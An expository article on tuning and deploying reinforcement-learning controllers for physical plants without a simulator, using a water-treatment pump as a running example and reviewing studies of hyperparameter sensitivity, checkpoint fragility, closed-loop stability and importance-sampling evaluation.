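# Deploying Reinforcement-Learning Controllers Without a Simulator: Sample Efficiency, Hyperparameter Tuning and Stability

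## The problem of tuning without a simulator

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program acts on a system, receives a score after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total score. Researchers have used it on robot arms, cooling systems and power stations. Most of the learning happens in a simulator, software that imitates the system, partly because learning takes many trials and partly because engineers must first find good settings for the learning algorithm, which takes many more. Many plants have no accurate simulator, so their engineers have to choose the settings and check that the controller will behave acceptably using old records and perhaps a few trials on the real equipment.

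### A pump in a water plant

Suppose a pump pushes water through a filter membrane in a small town's treatment plant. Once a second, a controller reads the sensors (membrane pressure, tank level and the cloudiness of the water) and sets the pump speed. This changes the readings, which the controller then reads again, in a cycle called the control loop. The readings make up the *state*, the pump speed is the *action*, and the *reward* is a number the engineer defines, such as the negative of the electricity used in that second, minus a penalty if the pressure leaves its safe range.

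The *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from its observations, now usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects over an episode (a run with a start and an end) or over a fixed period. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, often about 0.99.

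A *hyperparameter* is a setting of the learning algorithm that someone chooses before learning starts. Examples are the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, and the amount of exploration, which is how often the controller tries something other than its current best guess. DQN, an early and fairly simple deep-learning algorithm, has more than 14 hyperparameters, and *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that each new leading algorithm tends to have more than the last. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, such as the network's initial weights. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce quite different policies. A *checkpoint* is the policy saved at one moment of a run.

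The pump is invented, but plants like this one exist. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a membrane-filtration pilot in Drayton Valley, Alberta. The pilot had 480 sensor channels and more than two years of readings taken once a second, but no simulator. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), also about a drinking-water plant, reports that the project had neither an accurate simulator nor the money to commission one. It also gives a reason to want a better controller, which is that running such a plant can take up to 30% of a Canadian town's budget. In both projects, though, the learning program only predicted sensor readings and did not control any pumps.

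### What a simulator gives for free

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, define a simulator as software in which interactions have no consequences. An engineer can return a simulated pump to any earlier state and try again, or compare two speeds from the same state. She can also run a thousand copies at once, but she has only one real pump. PQN, one of the algorithms they examine, learns from up to 1,024 copies in parallel, and it became much slower when they cut it from 128 copies to one on a small video game.

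Failures in a simulator also damage no equipment. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a controller to swing up a pendulum mounted on a motorised cart. It succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor voltage between −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second. The cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Their model of the cart was good enough that a separate controller for balancing the pendulum transferred to the hardware without trouble. If a plant had no model at all, its first such failure would happen on the real machine.

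It is also hard to score hyperparameter settings without a simulator. Someone with a simulator can compare learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 by training a controller with each and comparing the returns. The owner of the pump has *logged data*, which are records of states, actions and rewards from an earlier controller or a human operator. The policy that controller or operator followed is called the *behaviour policy*. If the operators never ran the pump above 80% speed, the records contain no information about what happens at 95%. *Coverage* is how fully the logged data contain the states and actions that a new policy would visit. It limits *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a new policy's return from data that another policy produced. Someone training an image classifier can test every setting on labelled pictures held back from training, but *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*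 (2023) points out that reinforcement learning has no general-purpose procedure of that kind.

With a simulator, researchers can quickly run many control moves and train many policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) is close to the running example, except that its pumps were simulated in EPANET, a free program that computes flows in pipe networks. The controller made 50,000 moves on a small network and a million on a larger one before its final test, and a search program picked the hyperparameters. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares ten algorithms for learning from logged data, using 160,000 policies trained across 114 datasets.

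Adam White of the University of Alberta, in lecture slides titled *Reinforcement learning experiments that matter!*, lists what designers assume when they tune this way: that they have full access to the setting where the controller will work, that nothing breaks when they test a bad setting, and that tuning does not count. He calls tuning on a real water plant "likely infeasible". (His university is also home to several other works cited here, so some of this argument comes from one circle of researchers who work with one kind of plant.)

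### What a sweep would cost on the real pump

The ordinary way to tune is a sweep: try every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter, with several seeds for each combination so as not to mistake luck for merit. Four hyperparameters with five values each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Ten seeds each make 6,250 training runs. Suppose that a run takes a million steps, as on the larger pipe network, and that the machine takes 20 steps a second, roughly the pace of a robot arm. One run then lasts just under 14 hours, and the whole sweep takes

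6,250 × 1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 312,500,000 seconds,

or about 87,000 hours. That is ten years of running day and night.

A pump controller makes decisions less often than a robot arm controller. At one decision per second, the same sweep would take 198 years. Some controllers of physical systems act only every five minutes. At that rate, a single run of a million steps takes nine and a half years, so a sweep is infeasible.

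Nobody would run the full grid on hardware, and smaller searches take much less time. Testing 30 random combinations with one seed each would occupy the 20-step machine for about 17 days. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) drew 30 random combinations of seven hyperparameters for each of four algorithms and ran them on two robot tasks. Including follow-up experiments, this took more than 450 runs and 950 hours of robot time. It was possible because most runs lasted between 45 minutes and four hours, and because the robots were sturdy and nobody depended on them. One algorithm still explored so aggressively that the motors often overheated and overnight experiments failed. Mahmood and colleagues also note that a proper comparison would have needed several seeds per combination, whereas they had only one for most.

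Published figures for *sample efficiency*, meaning how few steps an algorithm needs to reach a given return, usually count only the steps of the final run. For the sweep above, that would be one million steps, although the whole sweep used 6.25 billion. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) acknowledges that its own trend lines have this gap, since papers often leave out the steps they spent on tuning, and suggests that the gap may matter less where people can tune in simulation. The owner of the pump does not have that option. *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Franke, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) proposes counting every step, including those used for tuning. Its method lets 20 differently configured learners share one pool of experience, which cut the total by up to a factor of ten on simulated walking robots and similar tasks.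 A tenfold reduction would shorten the ten years to one.

### Three ways to put a controller into service

What an engineer has to settle in advance depends on how much the controller may still change once it runs the pump.

An engineer can train a policy on the logged data and install it without further training. Before installing it, she must choose the algorithm, its hyperparameters, how long to train, and which checkpoint of which run to use. Picking the best of several trained policies from logged data alone is called *offline policy selection*. A wrong pick stays in the plant until somebody notices and replaces it. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) finds that most methods for learning from logs choose hyperparameters in one of two ways. Some tune them in the real environment, which the paper calls unrealistic. Others rank the settings by the returns that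 the learning algorithm predicts from the logs, with mixed success.

Alternatively, she can train a set of candidate policies from the logs, let a few of them run the pump under supervision, perhaps five policies for a day each, and keep the best. The number of real trials she can run is the *tuning budget*. Before the trials begin, she has to fix the candidates (and so the hyperparameters that produced them), the length of a trial, the score used to pick the best policy, and the limits at which an operator or a *run-time safeguard* takes over. A run-time safeguard is a separate mechanism that checks the controller's actions and can replace them. Trial length is hard to choose because a membrane that clogs over six weeks will look fine in all five day-long trials.

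The remaining option is to let the controller keep learning in service. The policy can then change, but its hyperparameters stay fixed, so the learning rate, amount of exploration, network size and initial policy all have to be right on the first day. Zhao and colleagues propose choosing them with a *calibration model*, a model of the plant learned from logged data and used only to compare hyperparameters. Their intuition is that this should be easier than choosing a final policy from the same logs, because a controller that still learns can gather fresh data and correct itself.

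That seems right but incomplete, because the correction happens on the real pump, where errors have real consequences. Vandergrift and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that doses chemicals in a water plant. Researchers commonly pause learning at intervals, switch off exploration and measure how well the current policy performs. But the plant runs the policy while it is still exploring, so the relevant measure is the return collected during learning.

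A short trial can also lead to the wrong settings for a long deployment. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) tuned DQN on the first 100,000 steps of a 10-million-step run, one percent of the controller's lifetime, then kept those settings for the rest. Performance later collapsed under all three rules they tried for choosing the best settings. One of the two tasks was balancing a pole under constant physics, so changes in the environment can't fully explain the collapse. On the other task, the short trial favoured a learning rate of 0.001 because faster learning looks good early, while tuning over the full lifetime favoured 0.0001. These were small simulated tasks with ten seeds each, and how badly performance would suffer in a real plant is unknown.

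The three ways can also be combined. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes practice as a repeated cycle of running a controller, analysing its data, and deploying a revised one. The paper is about systems that interact with people, such as health apps, but a plant could do the same with a fixed policy for each season.

### Two meanings of "stability"

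Machine-learning researchers and control engineers mean different things when they ask whether a learned controller is stable. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both meanings in its test of "reliability (stability)", which requires that the controller avoid severe oscillations in the machine and that training not depend critically on its random start.

Training is steady if different seeds, and successive checkpoints of one run, give policies of similar quality. Suppose that ten training runs for the pump, scored out of 100, give nine policies at 95 and one at 5, while another choice of hyperparameters gives ten policies at 84. The first choice has the higher average, 86, but the plant installs only one policy, and without a simulator the engineer may have no way to tell which of the ten is the bad one.

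The same training setup can produce both good and bad controllers. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports 50 training runs on a simulated industrial process, some of which solved the task while others got stuck at a very low reward. In White's example of DQN balancing a pole, controllers last about 125 steps on average, but hardly any individual controller is close to that average. Many drop the pole after about 35 steps, and a smaller group keeps it up for more than 250. Performance can also vary between checkpoints of the same run. *For SALE* (2023) compares the usual smooth learning curve of TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, with the curve of a single seed, and shows that large drops between nearby evaluations are common. According to *Moments Matter* (2026), policies with equal returns can still behave differently, and a slight change in a policy's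 parameters can cause a disproportionately large change in its behaviour.

*Closed-loop stability* means that the physical system, plant and controller together, returns to the target state or stays near it after a disturbance. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system settles at the target. Engineers prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path of a stable system. A high reinforcement-learning return does not prove stability, as a system with one variable shows.

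Let x be the error, measured as distance from the target, and u the control action. The error follows x_next = 1.2x + u, so it grows by a fifth at each step without control. Let the cost of a step be x² + 10u², the reward be minus the cost, and the discount factor be 0.5. The standard equations for this kind of problem give the exact optimal controller, u = −0.144x. Under this controller, x_next = 1.056x, so the error still grows fifteenfold in 50 steps. The total discounted cost stays finite only because the squared error grows by about 12% a step while the weight on each step's cost halves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal controller is u = −0.426x, which shrinks the error by 23% a step.

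de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a stranger example with two variables. Left alone, their system settles. Under the optimal controller it becomes unstable for discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12. Those values are far below the usual 0.99, and for this class of systems a discount factor close enough to 1 always restores stability, so discounting by itself should seldom be what wrecks a pump.

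Training in short episodes can do similar damage, even when the discount factor plays no part. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, trained a policy to move a peg until it touched a surface at a chosen spot. The policy scored well, yet some of its paths oscillated or drifted. A neural network can hold the peg near the goal for a whole training episode even though the system would eventually settle somewhere else, and the drift goes unseen if the episode ends before it appears. The errors in testing were less than half a percent and easy to miss, though Song and colleagues warn of extra tool wear. They quote Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, who complained in 1960 that engineers tacitly assumed optimal control was stable. They leave open how often learned controllers have this fault in practice.

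## Simulated studies of hyperparameters, seeds and checkpoints

An engineer who must fix the hyperparameters in advance wants to know how much they matter, which matter most, and whether values that worked elsewhere will work on her pump. Most of the evidence is precise because it comes from simulators, but it describes simulated robots and video games.

### A sweep of 162,864 policies

The broadest study of controllers trained from logs is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft released in September 2026. They used nearly a million hours of graphics-processor time to train 162,864 policies, compared with 6,750 in the largest earlier study they list. Half of their 114 datasets come from simulated robots and mazes with continuous actions, and half from Atari video games, where the controller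 presses one of a few buttons.

The researchers compared ten algorithms. Some only imitate the actions in the log. Behaviour cloning trains a network to repeat them, a filtered version first discards the lower-scoring episodes, and ACT predicts several actions at a time. Others, such as IQL, BCQ and CQL, also learn to estimate the return that each action leads to. They use these estimates to improve on the logged behaviour, with various precautions against trusting actions that the log does not contain. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 hyperparameter settings. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes in the simulator and rescaled its return so that random actions score 0 and the average episode in the dataset scores 1.

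Tuning changed which algorithms looked best. Over 49 datasets, BCQ ranked above IQL with the developers' recommended hyperparameters but below it after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which earlier comparisons often placed near the bottom, rose to the middle of the ranking for continuous actions, and its filtered version came first on Atari. CQL came last overall with continuous actions but third on Atari. The researchers suspected a bug, but CQL's original code did about as well as theirs. A published ranking may therefore partly reflect how much effort went into tuning each algorithm.

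Hyperparameters also affected scores more than random seeds did. In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between settings than between seeds of one setting. Without outlying settings, the figure was 83%. These percentages depend on how wide the search is, and here most learning rates ranged over a factor of a thousand. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting and the choice of seed mattered about equally. An engineer therefore gains most by avoiding bad settings, since among the good ones it is hard to tell whether a higher score comes from the setting or the seed.

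With continuous actions, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings. A simulator can test that many quickly. At 100 episodes per policy, testing them takes 2,500 to 5,000 episodes, which would last about seven to 14 years on the pump if each episode took a day.

To find out which hyperparameters mattered, the researchers computed the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score on each dataset, and expressed its size as a share of the total. On a typical dataset, the top three of the 12 tuned hyperparameters for VQ-BeT, another imitation method, accounted for 74.5% of the total. For BCQ, the top three of 11 accounted for 70.9%. The paper compares the VQ-BeT figure with 25%, the share any three would have if all 12 mattered equally. That baseline is too low because the three were picked after the fact for having the largest correlations, and they would make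 up about half of the total even if no hyperparameter mattered and every correlation were noise. Rank correlation also misses a hyperparameter whose best value is mid-range, because the score rises and then falls. A few hyperparameters do seem to account for most of the effect on the score, though the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

The few hyperparameters that matter vary between settings, which makes this finding less useful to the engineer. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for all five algorithms tested. With continuous actions, the most influential hyperparameter was the discount factor for BCQ, the network width for Decision Transformer, and the strength of the pull towards logged actions for ReBRAC. It also varied by dataset. VQ-BeT's most influential hyperparameter differed between two datasets of people operating the same simulated hand, one to hammer a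 nail and the other to turn a pen. Someone who tunes only the learning rate, as people often do, can therefore miss a more influential hyperparameter.

The researchers then tried to build better defaults. For each algorithm they took the best 10% of settings on every training task, pooled them, and used the median value of each hyperparameter. They tested the result on 25 tasks that they had kept out of the pool, with six algorithms:

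| Settings | Typical score | Average shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults of a standard software library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Medians from other tasks | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned on the task itself | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The typical score is the average of the middle half of the results. The medians gave about half of the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task, which is encouraging for someone who can't run trials. However, in a separate experiment on recommending algorithms, the researchers removed all relatives of the test task from the training data, and they don't mention doing so here. A held-out task such as a simulated hopper with expert data may therefore have had a close relative in the pool, while a pump would have none.

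### Measuring how much tuning an algorithm needs

Borrowed settings are safer if the algorithm does well without fresh tuning for each task. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a number. One first rescales the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Then

sensitivity = (average over tasks of the best score that any setting reaches on that task) − (highest average over tasks that any single setting reaches).

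The first term is the score when someone tunes afresh for each task, and the second is the score of the best compromise. Here is an invented example with two settings and three tasks:

| | Pump | Heater | Conveyor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Setting B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Better of the two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best compromise is B, so the sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The pump's owner would lose 0.3 by using B, and the conveyor's owner would lose nothing. Sensitivity means little without the tuned score, because an algorithm that scored 0.2 everywhere with either setting would have a sensitivity of zero.

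The paper applies the measure to PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The researchers tested plain PPO and six variants, each of which rescales some quantity inside the algorithm. Many people expected this rescaling to make tuning easier. The researchers tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, or 625 settings, on five simulated bodies that walk, hop or swim. They repeated every combination with 200 seeds, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

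No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Three variants rescale the *advantage*, the estimate of how much better an action is than what the policy usually does, and all three raised both the score and the sensitivity. For two of them, sensitivity rose by more than the score did. The researchers also counted how many of the four hyperparameters had to be tuned separately for each task to get within 5% of the fully tuned score. For some variants three were enough, while for others the score kept rising almost evenly with each hyperparameter tuned.

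They ignored any setting under which training diverged in more than 10% of runs, and left diverging runs out of the averages for the remaining settings. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms in a simulator. On a plant, however, a diverging run may be the most important result, so the measured sensitivity probably understates the risk of choosing a bad setting there.

In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) test how well an algorithm performs with one compromise setting for all tasks. They use a few seeds to pick the setting with the best average over all tasks, then rerun it with many seeds. In one trial, they ran DQN on six small tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with eight step sizes (learning rates) from 1/4096 to 1/32. None of the eight solved most of the tasks. Very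 few values worked well for both balancing the pole and crossing a map while avoiding puddles.

A close relative of DQN looked reliable when it was tuned separately for each task. But the single setting with the best average score across all six tasks did worse than random actions on two of them. Tuning on a sample of the tasks was also unreliable. When DQN was tuned on two tasks drawn at random, with three seeds, its score on the spacecraft task could fall almost anywhere between 0.05 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer who borrows settings from two other plants faces similar uncertainty.

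In Patterson and colleagues' experiments, the best step size also depended on how performance was measured. On the pole task, 1/1024 gave the best successful runs, 1/512 the highest average, and 1/128 the fewest complete failures. Failures matter most for a plant that installs a single untested policy, but papers usually report the setting with the highest average.

The tasks were tiny, DQN dates from 2013, and its replay buffer held at most 4,000 steps of experience. A newer algorithm might do much better.

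### Algorithms that run with fixed settings

DreamerV3 is the main example of such an algorithm. It learns a model of its environment from experience and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced it, and a version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The paper uses the same hyperparameters for every benchmark, whether the inputs are images or joint angles and whether the actions are button presses or motor forces. According to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), DreamerV3 has succeeded on more than 150 tasks with fixed hyperparameters. One of these tasks is collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human guidance, which it manages only occasionally.

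It achieves this largely by keeping numbers within a similar range across tasks. One technique replaces a value x with sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so the network never has to fit very large numbers. Another divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which is meant to let the same bonus for exploring suit tasks with rewards in the thousands and tasks with rewards in single points.

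This is a strong reply to Patterson and colleagues, because it shows that one setting can work on far more than six tasks, but somebody still had to find that setting. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists the values of the 2023 version, including a learning rate of 0.0001 for the learned model and a memory of one million steps. The preprint's current table has a learning rate of 0.00004, a memory of five million steps and a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights). The developers evidently revised the fixed settings between versions, presumably after comparing results on simulated benchmarks. Neither table gives the number of runs that went into choosing the values.

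Users also still have to choose some settings. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the core of DreamerV3's learned model has 512 units on one benchmark and 4,096 on the others, while the learning rate and batch size stay the same. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) takes its DreamerV3 settings for one set of robot-arm tasks from another paper and reuses them on two further sets because the tasks are similar. Users have to judge how similar two tasks are, which is easier for two simulated arms than for an arm and a filtration plant.

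DreamerV3's record is evidence about the second term of the sensitivity measure, the score of the best compromise. It doesn't show how much higher the score would be with tuning for each task. The PPO experiment gives some reason to measure this, since the two variants whose sensitivity rose by more than their score used DreamerV3's percentile scaling. That result doesn't show that DreamerV3 itself is sensitive, because DreamerV3 combines the scaling with many other techniques that PPO lacks.

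For the owner of the pump, a fixed setting is one that other people tuned on their own simulators. It costs her no trials, and she would be foolish not to start from it. How much she would lose by stopping there depends on how closely her pump resembles the tasks behind it. The closest thing here to a measurement is the JumpStart test, in which borrowed settings gave half of the benefit of tuning, and that was with other algorithms and inside simulators. (Researchers have also measured sensitivity on physical robots, which a later section covers.)

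### Sharp drops within a single run

The JumpStart researchers scored only the last checkpoint of each run, so their sweep offers no guidance on which checkpoint to install.

The usual learning curve, an average over several seeds, can also hide failures within individual runs. Suppose that each of ten runs scores 100 at nine evaluations out of ten and 0 at the tenth, and that exactly one run fails at each evaluation. The averaged curve is flat at 90, yet an engineer who stops a run at an arbitrary evaluation has a one in ten chance of installing a controller that doesn't work.

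Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how such drops arise in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. Learning algorithms compute each update from a random sample of recent experience, so the same policy can receive many different next updates. The researchers took 600 policies from three common algorithms (20 seeds per algorithm, ten checkpoints per seed). They made 1,000 copies of each policy, applied one independently sampled update to each copy, and ran it for 1,000 steps to measure its return. The policies and the simulator were deterministic during these runs, so the returns for a given policy differed only because of the updates.

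Policies with the same average return differed widely in how much their returns varied after an update. For some, nearly every update barely changed the return. For many others, up to roughly one in ten updates gave unexpectedly poor returns. The researchers counted an update as a failure if its return was at most half the most common result. When they compared a failing copy of a policy with a successful copy of the same policy, the two collected reward at nearly the same rate until the failing copy made a sudden mistake. A simulated walker fell over, which ended the episode, and a simulated cheetah got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward, though it sometimes recovered.

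Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, offer a theoretical reason to expect this on some tasks. They argue that the return can vary so irregularly with the policy's parameters that the gradient an algorithm tries to follow doesn't exist. The argument covers only certain classes of problem, which may well not include slow processes such as filtration.

It isn't clear that any of this matters for a policy that stays fixed after installation. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy which one small update can ruin may also be easily upset by small differences between simulator and machine, and they advise against deploying whatever policy a run ends with. This is plausible, but they tested changes to the policy's parameters, not to a physical machine. The concern is more direct for a controller that keeps learning in service, since it makes such updates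 constantly. A bad update may do little harm if the next one corrects it a second later, but it does more if the controller runs for a day between updates.

A policy's fragility depends partly on how it was trained. An evolution strategy improves a policy by trying random variations of its parameters and moving towards those that score well. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), policies trained this way tolerated random changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the definition of failure. But an evolution strategy has to run each variation to score it, so it is awkward to use on a single pump.

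*Moments Matter*, from January 2026, tries to make PPO's policies less fragile without testing alternative updates one by one. Ordinary PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the average return from each state. The researchers replaced it with one that predicts the whole range of possible returns. They then lowered the estimated advantage wherever the predicted range had heavy tails (a high kurtosis, in statistical terms) or was lopsided (a high skewness), so that the policy would steer away from states with extreme outcomes. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after one further update, averaged over ten seeds:

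| Simulated body | Ordinary PPO | Penalty on heavy tails | Penalty on lopsidedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 | 98 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker | 799 | 196 | 227 |

The penalty on heavy tails cut the spread by three quarters for the walker but increased it by more than half for the half-cheetah. With the new critic but no penalty, the walker's spread rose to 1,246. The paper's explanation is that ordinary PPO becomes erratic when its critic's predictions correlate poorly with the real returns. That correlation was 0.74 for the half-cheetah, 0.20 for the walker and about 0.5 for the other two tasks. These figures fit the explanation, but four tasks are limited evidence for it.

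An engineer would need to know whether her pump is more like the walker or the half-cheetah. To measure the correlation, the researchers generated 10,000 updates for each task and recorded the return of the resulting policies, which is hardly possible without a simulator. Each penalty also has a weight that someone must choose, so the remedy adds a hyperparameter.

### Keeping good checkpoints and rejecting bad updates

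A more direct remedy is to test policies during training and keep the best. *For SALE* builds this into an algorithm called TD7, which holds the policy fixed for several assessment episodes, saves it if it outperforms the best checkpoint so far, and then resumes training. At the end, TD7 returns the saved checkpoint rather than the latest policy.

TD7 ranks policies by their worst assessment episode. A policy that scores 95, 95, 95, 95 and 20 therefore ranks below one that scores 78 five times, even though its average is higher (80 against 78). The rule also saves time, because an assessment can stop as soon as one episode falls below the saved checkpoint's score. The algorithm trains on the assessment episodes afterwards, so they aren't wasted.

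A few episodes will often miss a rare failure, however. A policy that fails in one episode out of ten has a 59% chance of completing five episodes without failing (0.9⁵). A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 episodes for that policy, and 299 for one that fails once in a hundred. With day-long episodes on the pump, these tests would take about one month and ten months respectively. TD7 drops checkpoint selection when it learns only from logs, because there are no episodes in which to test the checkpoints.

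*Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) returns training to an earlier checkpoint when tests show that the policy has become worse. The method trains for 30 episodes, freezes the policy, and evaluates it for 20. It then pairs each of the 20 new returns with each of the 20 from an earlier checkpoint, and counts in how many of the 400 pairs the current policy did better. If the share is below 10% against any earlier checkpoint, training goes back to the checkpoint that beat the current policy most clearly. This improved DDPG, an older algorithm prone to collapse, on five of six simulated robot tasks, but made little difference to the steadier TD3. It also helped when the researchers doubled DDPG's learning rate or changed all the hyperparameters at random by up to half, so it gives some protection against poorly chosen hyperparameters.

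On a real plant the protection would come late, because with day-long episodes the method would check the policy only once every 50 days. Two fifths of all episodes also go to evaluation. The method would catch only large drops in performance. If a new policy matched an old one except for failing completely in one episode out of ten, it would still win about 45% of the pairs, far above the threshold. The comparison also assumes that conditions stay the same, since Dasagi and colleagues designed the method for a single unchanging task. If a river gets muddier in spring, a sound policy would score worse than it did in winter and might look like a failure.

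Some policies are surrounded by failures and others aren't, so a program could try to reject bad updates before they take effect by accepting an update only if the new policy's neighbourhood looks safe. To check the neighbourhood, the program has to apply many further updates and run each resulting policy. *Moments Matter* notes that this soon takes too much computation even in simulation when tasks are long or complicated. If the engineer mapped one policy's neighbourhood as thoroughly as Rahn and colleagues did, with 1,000 updates and 1,000 steps each, the pump would need a million seconds, or more than 11 days, at one decision per second. It would spend part of that time running the policies she wants to avoid. A smaller sample would take less time but miss more of the rare failures.

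### What a sweep leaves open about a real plant

The datasets used in these sweeps differ from a plant's logs in ways that could change which settings are best. Of the 57 JumpStart datasets with continuous actions, 32 come from controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Seven come from people and eight from hand-written control programs, the usual sources of a plant's data. Rankings of the ten algorithms carried over poorly from one source to another, and less well than between random groups of datasets. ACT did best on the human data and BCQ on the data from hand-written programs.

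All eight of those datasets show a point moving through a maze, so BCQ's result may have more to do with mazes than with hand-written programs. The sweep can't separate the two and includes no data from an industrial process, so it doesn't establish that an engineer with logs from a conventional controller should use BCQ.

The Atari datasets also differ from operating logs in coverage. A trained controller generated them while choosing its actions partly at random, so they show what happens after several different actions in similar situations. Logs from a pump that has run at the same three speeds for two years lack this variety. Many algorithms for learning from logs have a hyperparameter that limits how far the policy may stray from logged actions. A loose limit that did well on varied data could send the pump to speeds that are not in its logs. The sweeps do not measure how much tighter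 the limit would need to be.

Failures are also less serious in simulation. A simulated walker that falls loses only the reward it would have earned in the remaining seconds, so settings that maximise average return in a simulator may lead to more failures than would be acceptable in a plant, unless the engineer has built the consequences of failure into the reward.

Warnings from simulated studies apply to real equipment better than their recommended settings do. If no single step size suits DQN on six toy problems, nobody should assume that one suits every pump. But a simulated sweep can't identify the best step size for a particular pump. Whether that pump's own logs can identify it is partly a mathematical question, and depends mainly on how well the logs cover the relevant states and actions.

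## Theory of what logged data can reveal

An engineer who has trained a dozen pump policies from logs may want to know what return each would earn, or at least which is best. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines both tasks using ε, the error the engineer will tolerate, and δ, the risk she accepts of a larger error. In off-policy evaluation, a method receives a log and one *target policy*, whose return it must estimate. The method is sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is within ε of the policy's true average return. In offline policy selection, a method receives a log and a list of candidate policies. It is sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it picks earns within ε of the best one on the list.

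The theory concerns how many logged episodes a sound method needs. Selecting a policy looks easier than estimating its value, since we can know which of two policies is better without knowing by how much.

### Importance sampling

The most direct way to evaluate a target policy is to reweight the log so that it resembles what the target policy would have produced. Suppose the pump has only two speeds and each choice affects only the reward in that second. The slow speed always earns 1 and the fast speed 2. The behaviour policy ran the pump slowly 80% of the time, and the target policy would do so 20% of the time.

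*Importance sampling* multiplies each logged reward by a weight, which is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. This weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for slow records and 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for fast records. In a log with 80 slow and 20 fast records, the weighted rewards add up to 80 × 0.25 × 1 + 20 × 4 × 2 = 180. The average over the 100 records is 1.8, which equals the target policy's expected reward.

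*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) shows that this estimate is correct on average and that its expected squared error is (V₁ + V₂)/n, where n is the number of records. V₁ comes from noise in the rewards, and V₂ from chance variation in which actions the log contains. The pump's rewards have no noise, so V₁ is zero, but V₂ is 9.61, and the typical error with 100 records is √(9.61/100) = 0.31. If the log contained 25 fast records instead of 20, the estimate would be 2.19. A simpler method averages the rewards of each action separately and then combines the averages in the target policy's proportions. It gives 1.8 for both logs. The paper shows that this method avoids V₂ but is biased when the log lacks an action.

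Usually an action also affects later states, so importance sampling has to reweight whole episodes. The weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between the two speeds by a fair coin toss at every step, and the target policy follows one fixed plan for 20 steps, which is 20 seconds at one decision per second. A logged episode matches the plan with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all others get zero. With 1,000 logged episodes, the estimate is zero 99.9% of the time and about a thousand times too high otherwise. It is still correct on average, but any single estimate is useless.

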